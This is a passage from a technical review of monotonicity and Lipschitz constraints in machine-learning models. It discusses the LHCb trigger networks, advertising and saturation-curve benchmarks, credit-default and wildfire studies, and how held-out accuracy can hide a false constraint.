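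Real beauty decays become exponentially rarer as lifetime increases, but these mistaken combinations persist and dominate at long lifetimes. A network trained on such a sample can therefore give long-lived candidates lower scores, even though it is monotone in the inputs the designers chose as stand-ins for lifetime.

Lifetime is not an input, and the network has no access to its true value because the two or three tracks are usually only part of the decay. Albrecht and colleagues therefore state that nobody can formally guarantee a score that increases with lifetime. The guarantee covers the minimum transverse momentum and the minimum $\chi^2_{IP}$, each with all other inputs fixed. LHCb imposed these two constraints throughout Run 3, and imposed some further constraints on transverse momentum only from 2022 to 2024. The proof was sound, but the physicists needed monotonicity in quantities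 it did not cover.

Albrecht and colleagues tried to repair the networks by adding a penalty to the training loss. One version, DisCo, penalizes any statistical dependence between score and lifetime. The other, MoDe, compares the distribution of scores at different lifetimes and permits a smooth, monotone dependence. This lets the network still reject very short lifetimes, where most of the background lies, without being penalized.

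They tested both versions on simulated beauty decays and fitted a straight line to the efficiency above four picoseconds. Converted to percentage points, the results for one of the decays were:

| Network | Penalty | Change in efficiency per picosecond | Fitted efficiency at 4 picoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | None | −2.5 ± 0.4 | 61% |
| Two tracks | DisCo | −1.3 ± 0.5 | 58% |
| Two tracks | MoDe | −1.1 ± 0.2 | 61% |
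| Three tracks | None | −2.2 ± 0.3 | 65% |
| Three tracks | DisCo | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 62% |
| Three tracks | MoDe | −0.7 ± 0.6 | 64% |

Both penalties cut the decline by about half for two tracks and by more than half for three. Albrecht and colleagues prefer MoDe, partly because its slope for three tracks is nearly consistent with zero. That is weak support, since the uncertainty on that slope is almost as large as the slope itself, and the slopes for DisCo and MoDe agree within their errors. A better reason to prefer MoDe is that it flattened the efficiency without first lowering it, as the last column shows.

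Unlike the original constraint, a penalty of this kind guarantees nothing. It shapes the average relation between score and lifetime in the simulated sample, and it implies nothing about lifetimes or backgrounds missing from the simulation. But it does act on lifetime, which is the quantity the physicists care about. The networks in this test use both methods, so the score is provably monotone in a few inputs and has a learned tendency with lifetime.

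Some long-lived particles never reach the network. LHCb slides give HLT1 efficiencies for a hypothetical particle that emerges from a beauty decay and later decays into two muons. The efficiency was 30–50% for short lifetimes and below 10% for lifetimes over 100 picoseconds, because the relevant selections used only tracks that pass through the innermost detector. A particle that decays beyond that detector leaves no such track, so the network has no candidate to score. LHCb has since extended HLT1 to reconstruct tracks that begin further out, which helps supply the missing candidates. No constraint on the network could do this.

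### Performance on real data

LHCb performed well overall in Run 3. *End of successful proton proton collision data taking period* (LHCb, 2024) puts the efficiency for beauty and charm decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks) at two to three times that of earlier years. In July 2025, vom Bruch reported that HLT1's performance on that year's data greatly exceeded the goals set in 2014 and 2020. The experiment recorded 11.8 inverse femtobarns (a measure of the number of collisions) of proton data in 2025, its highest annual total (LHCb, 2025). By May 2026 the Run 3 total was about 28 inverse femtobarns (LHCb, 2026), compared with about 9 for Runs 1 and 2 together.

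The constrained networks can't be credited with all of this. For Run 3, LHCb also removed an older hardware stage that had rejected many collisions before any software processed them, replaced its tracking detectors and rewrote its reconstruction. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) states that the monotone Lipschitz network improves on the boosted trees of Run 2, but that comparison mixes the effect of the constraints with the effect of changing the type of model.

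The cleanest test of the Lipschitz constraint comes from another task in the same trigger. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe two small networks that recognize muons and electrons in HLT1. Both networks are made Lipschitz by the weight limits for which Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved universal approximation, and the paper describes no monotonicity constraint for either. For each network, the designers chose the smallest Lipschitz constant that did not reduce performance on validation data.

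They then distorted the simulated detector and compared each network with an otherwise identical one whose limit was too large to have any practical effect. For muons, they shifted two detector stations sideways in opposite directions by up to 20 millimetres. For electrons, they widened the particle showers that electrons produce in the calorimeter, which measures energy. In each case they held the rate of false identifications fixed and measured how many real muons or electrons the network still identified.

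Without distortion, the constrained and unconstrained networks performed identically, and small distortions barely affected either. With a distortion of 20 millimetres, the constrained muon network recognized 83% of muons and the unconstrained one 75%. With showers 30% wider, the constrained network recognized 81% of electrons and the unconstrained one 76%.

So the constraint did not reduce performance under normal conditions, and it helped when the detector was shifted a long way. The gain was modest, and Casais Vidal and colleagues say that shifts of this size go well beyond anything they expect during data taking. Much of the robustness came from combining several measurements in a network, with or without a Lipschitz limit. The single measurement that LHCb had previously used as its baseline for muons dropped from 75% efficiency to 49% after a shift of only 10 millimetres.

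The networks also outperformed the old selections in the undistorted simulation. At equal rates of false identification, the muon network was up to 1.3 times as efficient as its baseline. For electrons with momentum below 6 GeV, which is low for LHCb, efficiency rose from 12% to 69%. Each network has only about 500 parameters and takes less than 1% of HLT1's processing time. They have run stably in production, though all the published efficiencies come from simulation.

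Casais Vidal and colleagues considered a tighter limit, which would have protected the networks better against large distortions. They decided against it because it would have worsened discrimination under normal conditions. They suggest that this tradeoff may change on the upgraded collider, where they expect the detector's response to degrade significantly during data taking. CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 to install the upgrade and plans to start the new machine in 2030.

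## Experiments that hide the outer range: a noisy logarithm, advertising forecasts and saturation curves

Nobody can check how well the LHCb trigger performs on undiscovered particles. With simulated data, however, an experimenter can hide part of the range during training and then compare the model's predictions there with the true values. In the three experiments here, the target function is increasing, so the monotonicity constraint is correct and any error outside the training data has another cause.

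### A noisy logarithm

Before turning to particle collisions, Kitouni and colleagues tested their network on a problem with a single input. They drew points from y = log(x) and added Gaussian noise whose variance grew linearly with x, so the points with the largest x were the noisiest. They left a gap in the data, either at the outer end of the range or in the middle. They trained ordinary networks and monotone Lipschitz networks with λ = 1 on each of four noisy samples, using ten random seeds for each kind of network on each sample.

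Past the last data point, the unconstrained networks mostly followed the noise in the final one or two observations. Rocha and colleagues attribute this kind of extrapolation to the lack of data beyond the edge that could cause another kink in the curve. In the middle gap, the unconstrained networks were even less predictable. The monotone networks' curves were much smoother and never fell, even where the last few points strongly suggested a decline.

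The network's design already guaranteed that its output would not fall as x increased, so the experiment illustrates the guarantee more than it tests it. Kitouni and colleagues present the fitted curves without measuring their error. The guarantee is also loose, since with λ = 1 the slope can be anything from 0 to 2. The true curve rises by 0.69 between x = 10 and x = 20, but if the data ended at x = 10, the network could rise by anything from 0 to 20 over that range. The true slope is only 0.1 at x = 10 and keeps shrinking, which neither constraint captures.

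*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of a ninth-degree polynomial that closely matches sin(x) in a training window from −π to π but diverges from it outside. Other functions can match a logarithm in the same way. Requiring monotonicity rules out some of these, but still allows a curve that follows log(x) to the edge of the data and then stays flat, or one that continues in a rising straight line.

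Changing the inputs can help more. If a network receives sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x, its inputs lie on the same circle inside and outside the window, so a periodic target no longer requires extrapolation. Supplying log(x) would turn the noisy logarithm into a noisy straight line. But an analyst would only do this if they already suspected the function's shape.

### What a tighter bound promises

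Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the constraints act as strong regularization, which discourages the model from fitting noise. This suggests that the constraints should also reduce error outside the training data. In *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing*, Yang and Zhang (2026) prove a limited version of this for polynomials.

Yang and Zhang want to decide when a scanner has taken enough measurements of an image. Each new batch of measurements shows how far off the previous reconstruction was, and these errors should shrink as the scan proceeds. They fit a polynomial to the logarithms of the early errors and extrapolate it to later steps. With so few points, an ordinary polynomial can turn upwards just past the last one, so they require the fitted curve never to rise, even at future steps.

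Let E be the sum of squared gaps between the unconstrained fit and the true trend over the observed steps. Let D be the sum of squared gaps between the unconstrained fit and the monotone fit over the same steps. Finally, let C be the largest possible ratio between a polynomial's sum of squares over the future steps and its sum of squares over the observed steps, among polynomials of the chosen degree. Then

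$$\text{future squared error} \le C\,E \quad \text{(unconstrained)},$$

$$\text{future squared error} \le C\,(E-D) \quad \text{(monotone)}.$$

The first line holds because the difference between the fit and the true trend is itself a polynomial of that degree. The second holds because the monotone fit is the projection of the unconstrained fit onto the set of monotone polynomials, meaning the closest member of that set. This set is convex and contains the true trend, and projecting onto a convex set reduces the squared distance to every member of the set by at least D.

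However, reducing the upper bound on the error does not guarantee a better prediction. Suppose the truth is 1 everywhere, the observations at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 3 and 2, and we fit a straight line that is not allowed to fall. The unconstrained line passes through all three points, so E = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The best non-falling line is flat at 3, which gives D = 2 and cuts the total squared error over the observed points to 12. For a prediction at x = 3, C is 7/3, so the upper bound on the squared error drops from 32.7 to 28. But the unconstrained line correctly predicts 1 at x = 3, while the monotone line is off by 2.

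The constraint was true and improved the fit where there were data, but it made this prediction worse. Yang and Zhang note that their theorem compares upper bounds and does not imply a smaller actual error in every dataset. The theorem also requires polynomials of high enough degree to represent the true trend exactly. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the previous experiment.

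### Campaigns both dearer and longer

A larger experiment does report errors. In *R&F-Inventory*, Peng, Bai and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, for forecasting "reach and frequency" advertising campaigns. The advertiser chooses an audience, a number of days and a cap on how often each person may see the advertisement, such as three times in five days. The platform then predicts how many times it can show the advertisement (impressions) and how many people will see it (reach) at different budgets.

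The outcomes come from a simulation based on the advertisements shown to a sample of users. For a given price per thousand impressions, the simulation inserts the new advertisement wherever it can replace a cheaper one without exceeding the cap. Peng and colleagues repeated this at 53 prices.

Monotonicity therefore holds by construction. When the price rises, the campaign can still replace every advertisement it could before, plus others, and extra days add more opportunities. In a live auction, competitors might respond to a higher bid by raising their own, but this can't happen with recorded advertisements.

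The test set contains the campaigns that exceed both a price threshold and a length threshold. All others are available for training. Under this formal rule, the training data also include expensive short campaigns and cheap long ones, although Peng and colleagues describe the training set as containing only cheap, short campaigns. The models are therefore trained on high prices and long schedules separately, and must extrapolate to the combination.

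| Model | Treatment of monotonicity | Mean absolute error, impressions | Mean absolute error, reach | Pairs in the wrong order, impressions | Pairs in the wrong order, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | None | 442,453 | 779 | 61% | 56% |
| POSNN | Built in | 15,314 | 430 | 0% | 0% |
| Smooth min-max network | Built in | 11,841 | 344 | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic network | Built in | 11,979 | 260 | 0% | 0% |
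| PWL | Penalty, going by the paper it cites | 10,298 | 301 | 0% | 0% |
| Hint | Penalty | 16,227 | 444 | 31% | 11% |

The last two columns give the violation rate, which is the share of the benchmark's campaign pairs in which the model predicts a lower number for the larger campaign. The two campaigns in a pair have the same audience and cap, and the larger one costs at least as much and runs at least as long as the other.

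Peng and colleagues conclude that models with explicit monotonicity constraints consistently outperform unconstrained or weakly constrained ones. On impressions, the trees' error is about 27 to 43 times that of the other models. But the trees are the only unconstrained model in the comparison, and they also differ from the others in ways besides the constraint.

Trees go flat outside their data, so they cannot continue a rising trend into the missing corner, where campaigns are both expensive and long. An ordinary ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line and would probably keep rising there, since the data rise with both price and length. The benchmark doesn't include such a network, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the constraint and how much from replacing trees with networks. It also lacks boosted trees with the standard monotone option, which would have shown how much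 the constraint helps without switching to a network.

The Hint model is the closest to an unconstrained network here. It ordered 31% of the impression pairs wrongly, yet its mean error was only 6% higher than that of POSNN, which ordered none wrongly. This suggests that much of the advantage over the trees came from the type of model rather than the constraint. The constraint may still have prevented some very large errors. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 39,577 for Hint and between 21,946 and 24,527 for the three models with built-in constraints.

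Flat extrapolation does not fully explain the trees' results. Predicting the same number for two campaigns does not count as a violation, so a flat model would have a violation rate of zero. Random ordering would give about 50%, but the trees reached 61%. Their error on impressions was also far larger than the other models', while their error on reach was only about two to three times as large, even though both quantities are monotone and come from the same simulation. Something else probably went wrong with the trees' impression forecasts, perhaps in tuning or scaling, so the reach column is the safer guide to how much the other models gained.

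None of the models used the *exposure ceiling*, which Peng and colleagues derive from the cap. If a person can see the advertisement at most K times in any W days, then over T days they can see it at most K⌈T/W⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a cap of three in five days, a person can see the advertisement at most six times in a ten-day campaign, so impressions cannot exceed six times the reach.

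Monotonicity sets a lower limit on the forecast for a larger campaign but no upper limit, so the ceiling on impressions per person would add useful information. The benchmark's models predict impressions and reach separately, so even if both forecasts are monotone, together they could imply seven impressions per person. Peng and colleagues left the ceiling out of the evaluation because no model represented it.

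### Penalties and built-in constraints

A *hard constraint* is built into the model and restricts the functions it can represent. A *soft penalty* lets the model break the constraint but increases the training loss when it does. In 2021, Kitouni and colleagues described the leading approach as penalizing negative slopes during training and then certifying that the finished network was monotone. Without the certificate, the network is not guaranteed to be monotone.

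This matters more outside the training data, because a penalty acts only at the inputs where the training algorithm evaluates it. If those are all training examples, nothing directly discourages the model's predictions from falling beyond the range of the data. The algorithm could also evaluate the penalty at invented inputs, since comparing two predictions requires no observed outcomes, but it can check only finitely many.

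The advertising benchmark's apparent support for hard constraints depends on counting PWL as a hard-constrained model. Peng and colleagues group it with the models that have explicit constraints, but the paper they cite for it, by Akhil Gupta and colleagues, proposes a penalty. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, classify both that method and Hint as soft penalties. If the benchmark used the cited method, penalties produced both the lowest and the highest impression error among the five monotone models. PWL's violation rate of zero would then apply only to the tested pairs, with no guarantee for others.

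A penalty can discourage slow increases as well as decreases. Salim and colleagues propose one that fits a straight line to the model's own predictions against a chosen input, then penalizes the model wherever its predictions rise more slowly than that line. A logarithm always rises, but its outer part rises more slowly than a straight line fitted to the whole curve, so the penalty would push up the slope just where extrapolation begins. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the linear reference can introduce bias when the true relationship is curved.

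The experiments used synthetic data and ride-hailing trips in Chicago, split 80/20 into training and test data, and did not deliberately withhold any range. The reported gains are also hard to interpret because they use the best of five penalty weights for each input and network. For one network and one commuting input, the mean squared error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4.

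### Saturation curves

The advertising benchmark could not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the rest of the model. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, separated the two by changing one component at a time. A saturation curve rises from zero and levels off at a plateau, as when gas molecules fill the available sites on a surface. Experimenters typically want to find the input at which the response reaches 95% of the plateau, and each measurement is expensive.

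Navabi and Takoudis build the curve from smooth steps, each of which rises once from 0 to 1. Adding these steps with non-negative weights always produces an increasing curve that starts at zero. The method samples 500 such curves that are plausible given the data, and a roughness penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring weights. (This penalty is about smoothness. Monotonicity is built in.)

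They tested it on five types of simulated curve, each with a plateau of 1 and a true 95% point at 2.0 seconds. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Each run started with five measurements and added 15 more, always where the model's uncertainty was highest. They tested other models the same way, including *Gaussian processes*, flexible curve-fitting models that estimate their own uncertainty but need not be monotone. The table gives the average error along the rising part of the curve, over 50 runs for each type.

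| Model | Increasing by construction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, ordinary input scale | No | 0.095 |
| Gaussian process, logarithmic scale | No | 0.053 |
| Gaussian process, logarithmic scale, starting at zero | No | 0.049 |
| Monotone steps, no roughness penalty | Yes | 0.078 |
| Monotone steps with roughness penalty | Yes | 0.039 |

Changing the input scale nearly halved the Gaussian process's error, and adding the roughness penalty halved the monotone model's. Monotonicity alone did not help, since the monotone model without the penalty was less accurate than the comparable Gaussian process. The full model's lead also came mostly from its choice of measurements. When Navabi and Takoudis gave the best Gaussian process the same measurements, its error was only 7% higher than the full model's.

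This qualifies the conclusion that Kitouni and colleagues drew from the noisy logarithm. An increasing curve can still fit noise by rising steeply to a high reading and then staying flat. Their network also had a limit on its slope, which restricts such jumps, so the smoothness they saw may come more from the Lipschitz constraint than from monotonicity.

Monotonicity did give the experimenter's question a single answer, because an increasing curve crosses the 95% level only once. The average curve of the best Gaussian process dipped somewhere in 70% of fits, and a curve that dips can cross that level several times. The monotone model's 95% intervals for the crossing point contained the true value in 94% of runs, compared with 64% for the Gaussian process. Navabi and Takoudis caution that part of this difference arises because their Gaussian process treats its estimated settings as exact.

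They also tried to repair the Gaussian process afterwards by replacing each sampled curve with the nearest increasing one. The error stayed the same, and the intervals contained the true value in only 61% of runs. So projection can restore monotonicity without improving accuracy, which is consistent with Yang and Zhang's caveat. However, this test was inside the measured range.

The main experiment always included a measurement at the largest input, 5 seconds, where the curves had almost levelled off, so it required no extrapolation. In a separate test, Navabi and Takoudis stopped the measurements at 0.5 seconds, while the curves were still rising. The method uses the response at the largest measured input as the plateau, so on average it put the plateau at 0.61 instead of 1. It recommended an input of 0.46 seconds, which delivered 59% of the true plateau instead of 95%. The interval around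 this recommendation was about one-twentieth of its usual width.

The monotonicity constraint was true throughout this test, and the error came from assuming that the curve had levelled off by the last measurement. Monotonicity implies only that the plateau is at least as high as the response at the edge of the data. Because the interval was narrow, a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

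As a separate check, Navabi and Takoudis propose computing the share of the fitted plateau that the curve gains over the last doubling of the input. This share averaged 6% with the full window and 34% with the short one. A cutoff of 15% caught 84% of the badly shortened runs, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of runs when the window ended at 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to include the true 95% point. The check uses only the measured range, so it could not detect a curve that levels off for a while and then rises again.

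The method has no comparable check for a response that peaks and then falls, and would fit an increasing curve to such data. Navabi and Takoudis therefore advise using it only where the experimenter knows in advance that the response never falls.

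## Credit default and wildfire severity: what held-out accuracy says about a wrong constraint

The experiments above imposed monotonicity constraints that were true, but in practice an analyst often can't be sure that a constraint is true. The obvious check is to hold out some data, train the model on the rest with and without the constraint, and compare the accuracy of the two versions on the held-out data. A false constraint should reduce accuracy, and sometimes reduces it a lot, but it can also pass this check for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

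### Five credit datasets

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, made this comparison for models that predict whether a borrower will default. He used five public datasets: 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, about 10,500 Polish companies, 1,000 German borrowers, 150,000 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition, and about a million loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. The models were boosted trees from three widely used libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost).

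Koklev chose the sign of each constraint from economic reasoning and earlier credit research. For example, predicted risk had to rise with late payments and debt burden, and fall with income. Koklev also checked the signs against the training data, without using the test data, and left inputs with mixed evidence unconstrained.

The constrained and unconstrained models used the same inputs, the same training and test cases, and the same candidate settings. The main measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev defines the *price of monotonicity* as the percentage by which the constraint lowers the AUC. For example, a price of 2.9% would lower an AUC of 0.80 to 0.777.

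Koklev measured uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples with replacement from the test cases and scoring both models on each sample. Because both models are scored on the same borrowers, an unusually easy or hard sample affects them alike, and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores. The resulting intervals don't account for chance variation in the original split into training and test data, which Koklev made only once per dataset.

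Across the 15 combinations of dataset and library, the constraints reduced held-out performance by roughly zero to 2.9%. CatBoost gained 0.5% on the German data, which is within the margin of error. The loss never exceeded 0.2% on the two largest datasets. One of these is Lending Club, where the models trained on loans issued up to 2015 and predicted loans from 2017 and 2018.

### Reversing every sign

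A small loss in accuracy could mean that the constraints barely affect the model. Koklev therefore retrained XGBoost with the sign of every constraint reversed, so that, for example, higher income had to raise the predicted risk.

| Dataset | Inputs constrained | AUC lost, chosen signs | AUC lost, reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
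| Taiwanese cards | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German borrowers | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 8.6% |

The percentages make the damage look smaller than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A 21.2% loss would lower a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.63, removing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

So held-out accuracy can expose wrong constraints. They were obvious on Give Me Some Credit because all the signs were wrong at once, but a careful analyst is more likely to get one or two wrong among many that are right.

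One of the constraints on the Taiwanese data may be wrong. Koklev required risk to rise with the customer's credit limit, on the grounds that larger limits go with higher default risk. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that in the same data the share of customers who default falls as the limit rises, as one would expect if banks give larger limits to safer customers. Koklev also required risk to rise along the numerical codes for marital status, which have no natural order. The nine Taiwanese constraints together reduced AUC by at most 1.2% in any library, which gives no reason to check the credit limit in particular.

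### Why a false constraint can be cheap

Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, gives a general reason. Suppose we constrain a set S of inputs. Let H be all the models that the method can produce, C those that satisfy the constraint, and A those that ignore the inputs in S altogether. Write R for the lowest error that any model in a class achieves. Then:

1. A model that ignores an input doesn't change when that input changes, so it never falls and never rises. Every model in A is therefore in C, and every model in C is in H.
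2. Adding models to a class can't make its best member worse, so $R(H) \le R(C) \le R(A)$.
3. Subtracting R(H) gives

$$0 \;\le\; R(C) - R(H) \;\le\; R(A) - R(H).$$

The middle term is the accuracy lost by imposing the constraint. The right-hand term is the *ablation gap*, the accuracy lost when the inputs in S are removed from the model and the others are kept. So a constraint can never reduce accuracy by more than removing the constrained inputs would.

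The proof doesn't assume that the constraint is true, and it works for any measure of error. It also covers a Lipschitz limit on the inputs in S, because a model that doesn't use those inputs has zero slope in each of them. It covers soft penalties too, as long as the penalty is zero for such a model.

A false monotonicity constraint can remove all the accuracy gained from using a feature. Suppose the only input, x, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is always 1 − x. An unconstrained model makes no errors. A model whose prediction may not fall as x rises is wrong at least half the time, and so is a model that does not use x. Kriuk uses this example to show that no tighter bound holds in general.

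The bound also applies to reversed constraints, which helps to interpret the credit results. Reversing the signs on Give Me Some Credit lowered AUC by 21.2%, so the six constrained inputs must contribute at least about that much. (The theorem compares the best possible models, and trained ones can deviate a little.) The chosen signs could therefore have lowered AUC by more than 20%, but they lowered it by only 0.2%, which is good evidence that, taken together, they suit these borrowers. On the German data, the reversed signs lowered AUC by 2.5% and the chosen signs by 1.1%. With 300 test cases, neither loss is distinguishable from zero, so the small loss from the chosen signs is hardly evidence that they suit those borrowers.

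Koklev takes the large losses as proof that the constraints cannot have no effect on the models. That's correct, but a model can satisfy a constraint by not using the constrained input, and it loses little accuracy by doing so when other inputs carry the same information.

### Wildfires with and without a map

Kriuk measured how much the other inputs matter, using 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia. The model classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire, which the study treats as an order of increasing severity. The constrained inputs were four weather variables. According to the textbook rule, severity should rise with temperature and wind and fall with humidity and rain. The model also had latitude and longitude as unconstrained inputs.

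About 89% of the records are wildfires, so plain accuracy would reward a model for always answering "wildfire". Kriuk used macro-F1 instead. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class that the model finds, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three classes. Always answering "wildfire" scores 0.3132. With a random division into training and test data, boosted trees scored as follows:

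| Inputs | Unconstrained | Monotone in weather | Cost of constraint | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and coordinates | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
| Weather only | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |

The same constraint cost seven times as much when the model had no coordinates. (In these runs the sign for each weather variable came from the training data. With the textbook signs the costs were almost the same, 0.0501 and 0.3516.)

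A model given only coordinates scores 0.7028, because fires in the same place tend to be of the same type. A model that includes coordinates can therefore lose much of what it learned from the weather and still score well. Kriuk calls the coordinates a shield. Most analysts would include them because they raise accuracy, and would then report that adding the physics barely reduced it.

Without coordinates, the constraint removed 82% of the accuracy gained from the weather variables, but this may be weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. Unconstrained trees may have used particular combinations of temperature, humidity, wind and rain to recognize a place or a day, which a monotone model can't do and which says little about how weather affects fires. When the test fires came from different areas than the training fires, the drop in accuracy without coordinates shrank to 0.1317, which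 gives this explanation some support. The textbook rule is also an odd fit for this outcome, because whether a fire is a controlled burn depends partly on when people choose to light one.

Shielding is not limited to maps. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) imposed seven constraints on a bladder cancer model, some of which contradicted the pattern in their data. The AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, because the model almost stopped using the inputs whose constraints conflicted with the data and relied on others.

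### Stricter tests can make the constraint look cheaper

A random split puts neighbouring fires in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easy. A stricter test withholds whole squares of the map. This might expose a false constraint, since the model has to predict for areas absent from its training data. Kriuk tried squares of four sizes, measured in degrees of latitude and longitude.

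| Test data | Unconstrained, all inputs | Coordinates only | Ablation gap | Cost of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.8316 | 0.7028 | 0.1288 | 0.0473 |
| 1° squares | 0.6534 | 0.5592 | 0.0942 | 0.0456 |
| 2° squares | 0.6029 | 0.5602 | 0.0427 | 0.0179 |
| 5° squares | 0.5854 | 0.5670 | 0.0184 | 0.0229 |
| 10° squares | 0.5218 | 0.5168 | 0.0050 | −0.0139 |

As the squares grew, the constraint's measured harm to accuracy shrank and finally became a small gain, even though the constraint was just as wrong. The weather patterns the trees learned in one region carried over poorly to others, so the weather variables helped less and the constraint had less accuracy to remove. With 10° squares, the ablation gap is 0.0050, so even a completely backwards rule could lower the best model's score by no more than that.

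Withholding part of the range, as in the previous section, is therefore informative about a constraint only if the constrained inputs still help prediction there. Two studies may also report different losses in accuracy from the same constraint simply because they divided their data differently.

The last two rows contain results that could not occur with the best possible models. With 5° squares the cost exceeds the ablation gap, and with 10° squares the constrained model beats the unconstrained one, even though the unconstrained class includes every constrained model. Kriuk uses such reversals to measure the noise in the experiment. Among 318 pairs of models in which one class contains the other, the smaller class did better 18 times, by up to 0.0220. By this measure, any cost below 0.0220 is too small to interpret, including the 0.0179 for 2° squares.

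The yardstick is rough, because a constrained model can do better by fitting less noise, and because Kriuk ran everything with a single random seed, so the true noise may be larger. Before testing a constraint, it is still worth training two models, one with all the inputs and one without those to be constrained, which takes little work. If the two are about equally accurate, the experiment can't measure how much accuracy is lost by constraining those inputs, and there is no point in running it.

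### A rule the model breaks half the time

If the accuracy lost by imposing a constraint can't show that the constraint is true, an analyst might instead check whether the unconstrained model follows it. Kriuk also did this, moving one weather variable slightly up and down with all other inputs fixed and recording the direction in which the prediction changed. Predictions from the unconstrained model with all inputs moved against the textbook rule about 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet enforcing the rule on the same model lowered held-out accuracy by only 0.0501 with random test data and 0.0143 with 2° squares.

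Kriuk shows that how often a model breaks a monotonicity rule is logically independent of how much accuracy it loses when the rule is enforced. Someone who looked at only one of these results could conclude either that the model has failed to learn the physics or that the physics can be enforced without losing accuracy. Suppose the outcome depends on only one input, and the model adds a downward slope in another, too small to change any of its decisions. The model then breaks an "increasing" rule for that other input everywhere, but enforcing the rule doesn't reduce its accuracy. When an input hardly matters given the rest, nothing in training ensures that the model gets its direction right.

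The directions matched the textbook better when averaged over many fires. In all 15 rounds of training, temperature had a positive average effect and humidity a negative one, which are the textbook signs. Rain had the textbook sign in only nine rounds, and its effect was clearly different from zero in two. When Kriuk split the wildfire class into forest fires and natural fires, rain had a clear effect with the textbook sign in all 15. Whether the data appeared to contradict the textbook on rain therefore depended on how finely the fires were labelled.

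### Bedrooms and floor area

A constraint can also be false because its direction comes from the wrong association. Houses with more bedrooms tend to sell for more, but this doesn't justify requiring a price model to increase in the number of bedrooms. The constraint applies with all other inputs fixed, and if floor area is one of them, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms and not necessarily a higher price.

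Pearson's *Multiple Regression* (2014), a textbook chapter, fits a straight-line model to 894 American home sales:

$$\text{price} = 308{,}100 + 135 \times \text{square feet} - 43{,}346 \times \text{bedrooms}.$$

This gives the following predictions for four houses:

| Bedrooms | Square feet | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | $356,400 |
| 3 | 1,500 | $380,600 |
| 4 | 2,000 | $404,700 |
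| 3 | 1,000 | $313,100 |

In the first three rows, floor area grows with the number of bedrooms, and the price rises by about $24,000 with each extra bedroom. The last row has the same floor area as the first but one more bedroom, and its price is $43,000 lower.

For straight-line models fitted by least squares, the overall slope in one input exactly equals its held-fixed slope plus the other input's slope times the amount by which the other input typically rises per unit of the first. In *Worksheet 23*, a class exercise, Hardin (2026) fits the logarithm of price for homes in Los Angeles. The coefficient on bedrooms is +0.532 when it is the only input and −0.123 when the model also includes the logarithm of floor area, which has a coefficient of 1.66. A home with one more bedroom therefore sells for about 70% more overall but about 12% less at the same floor area. These coefficients imply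 that an extra bedroom goes with roughly 48% more floor area.

The direction of a feature's effect, with other features held fixed, can also change over time. *Changes in Risk Appreciation, and Short Memory of House Buyers* (Mendoza, Dunker and Reale, 2023) found that in Christchurch, New Zealand, each extra bedroom was associated with a price about 4.5% lower in sales from May 2020 to June 2021, with floor area and other features held fixed. In the year before the country's 2020 lockdown, the effect was close to zero.

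Suppose an analyst requires the textbook model's predicted price to increase with bedrooms. The best-fitting coefficient is negative, so the best permitted coefficient is zero, and the constrained model ignores bedrooms. This false constraint therefore increases the error by exactly the ablation gap. The published figures imply that the squared error on these sales rises by 1.3%, and the share of price variation that the model explains falls from 14.6% to 13.5%. Few people would notice such a small change, since the original model already predicts poorly.

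The wrong constraint would become noticeable if someone used the model to value conversions. Dividing a two-bedroom house into four bedrooms without adding floor area lowers its price by about $87,000 according to the original equation, and by nothing according to the constrained model. Among such houses, the number of bedrooms changes while floor area does not, so the bedroom count matters a great deal to the prediction and the ablation gap is large. The gap was small in ordinary sales because builders usually add bedrooms and floor area together. Kriuk makes the same point about wildfires, where a wrong sign can do unlimited harm outside the original distribution without affecting ordinary test accuracy, and the inputs that made the constraint look harmless don't help where there are no data.

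### Signs for 41 financial ratios

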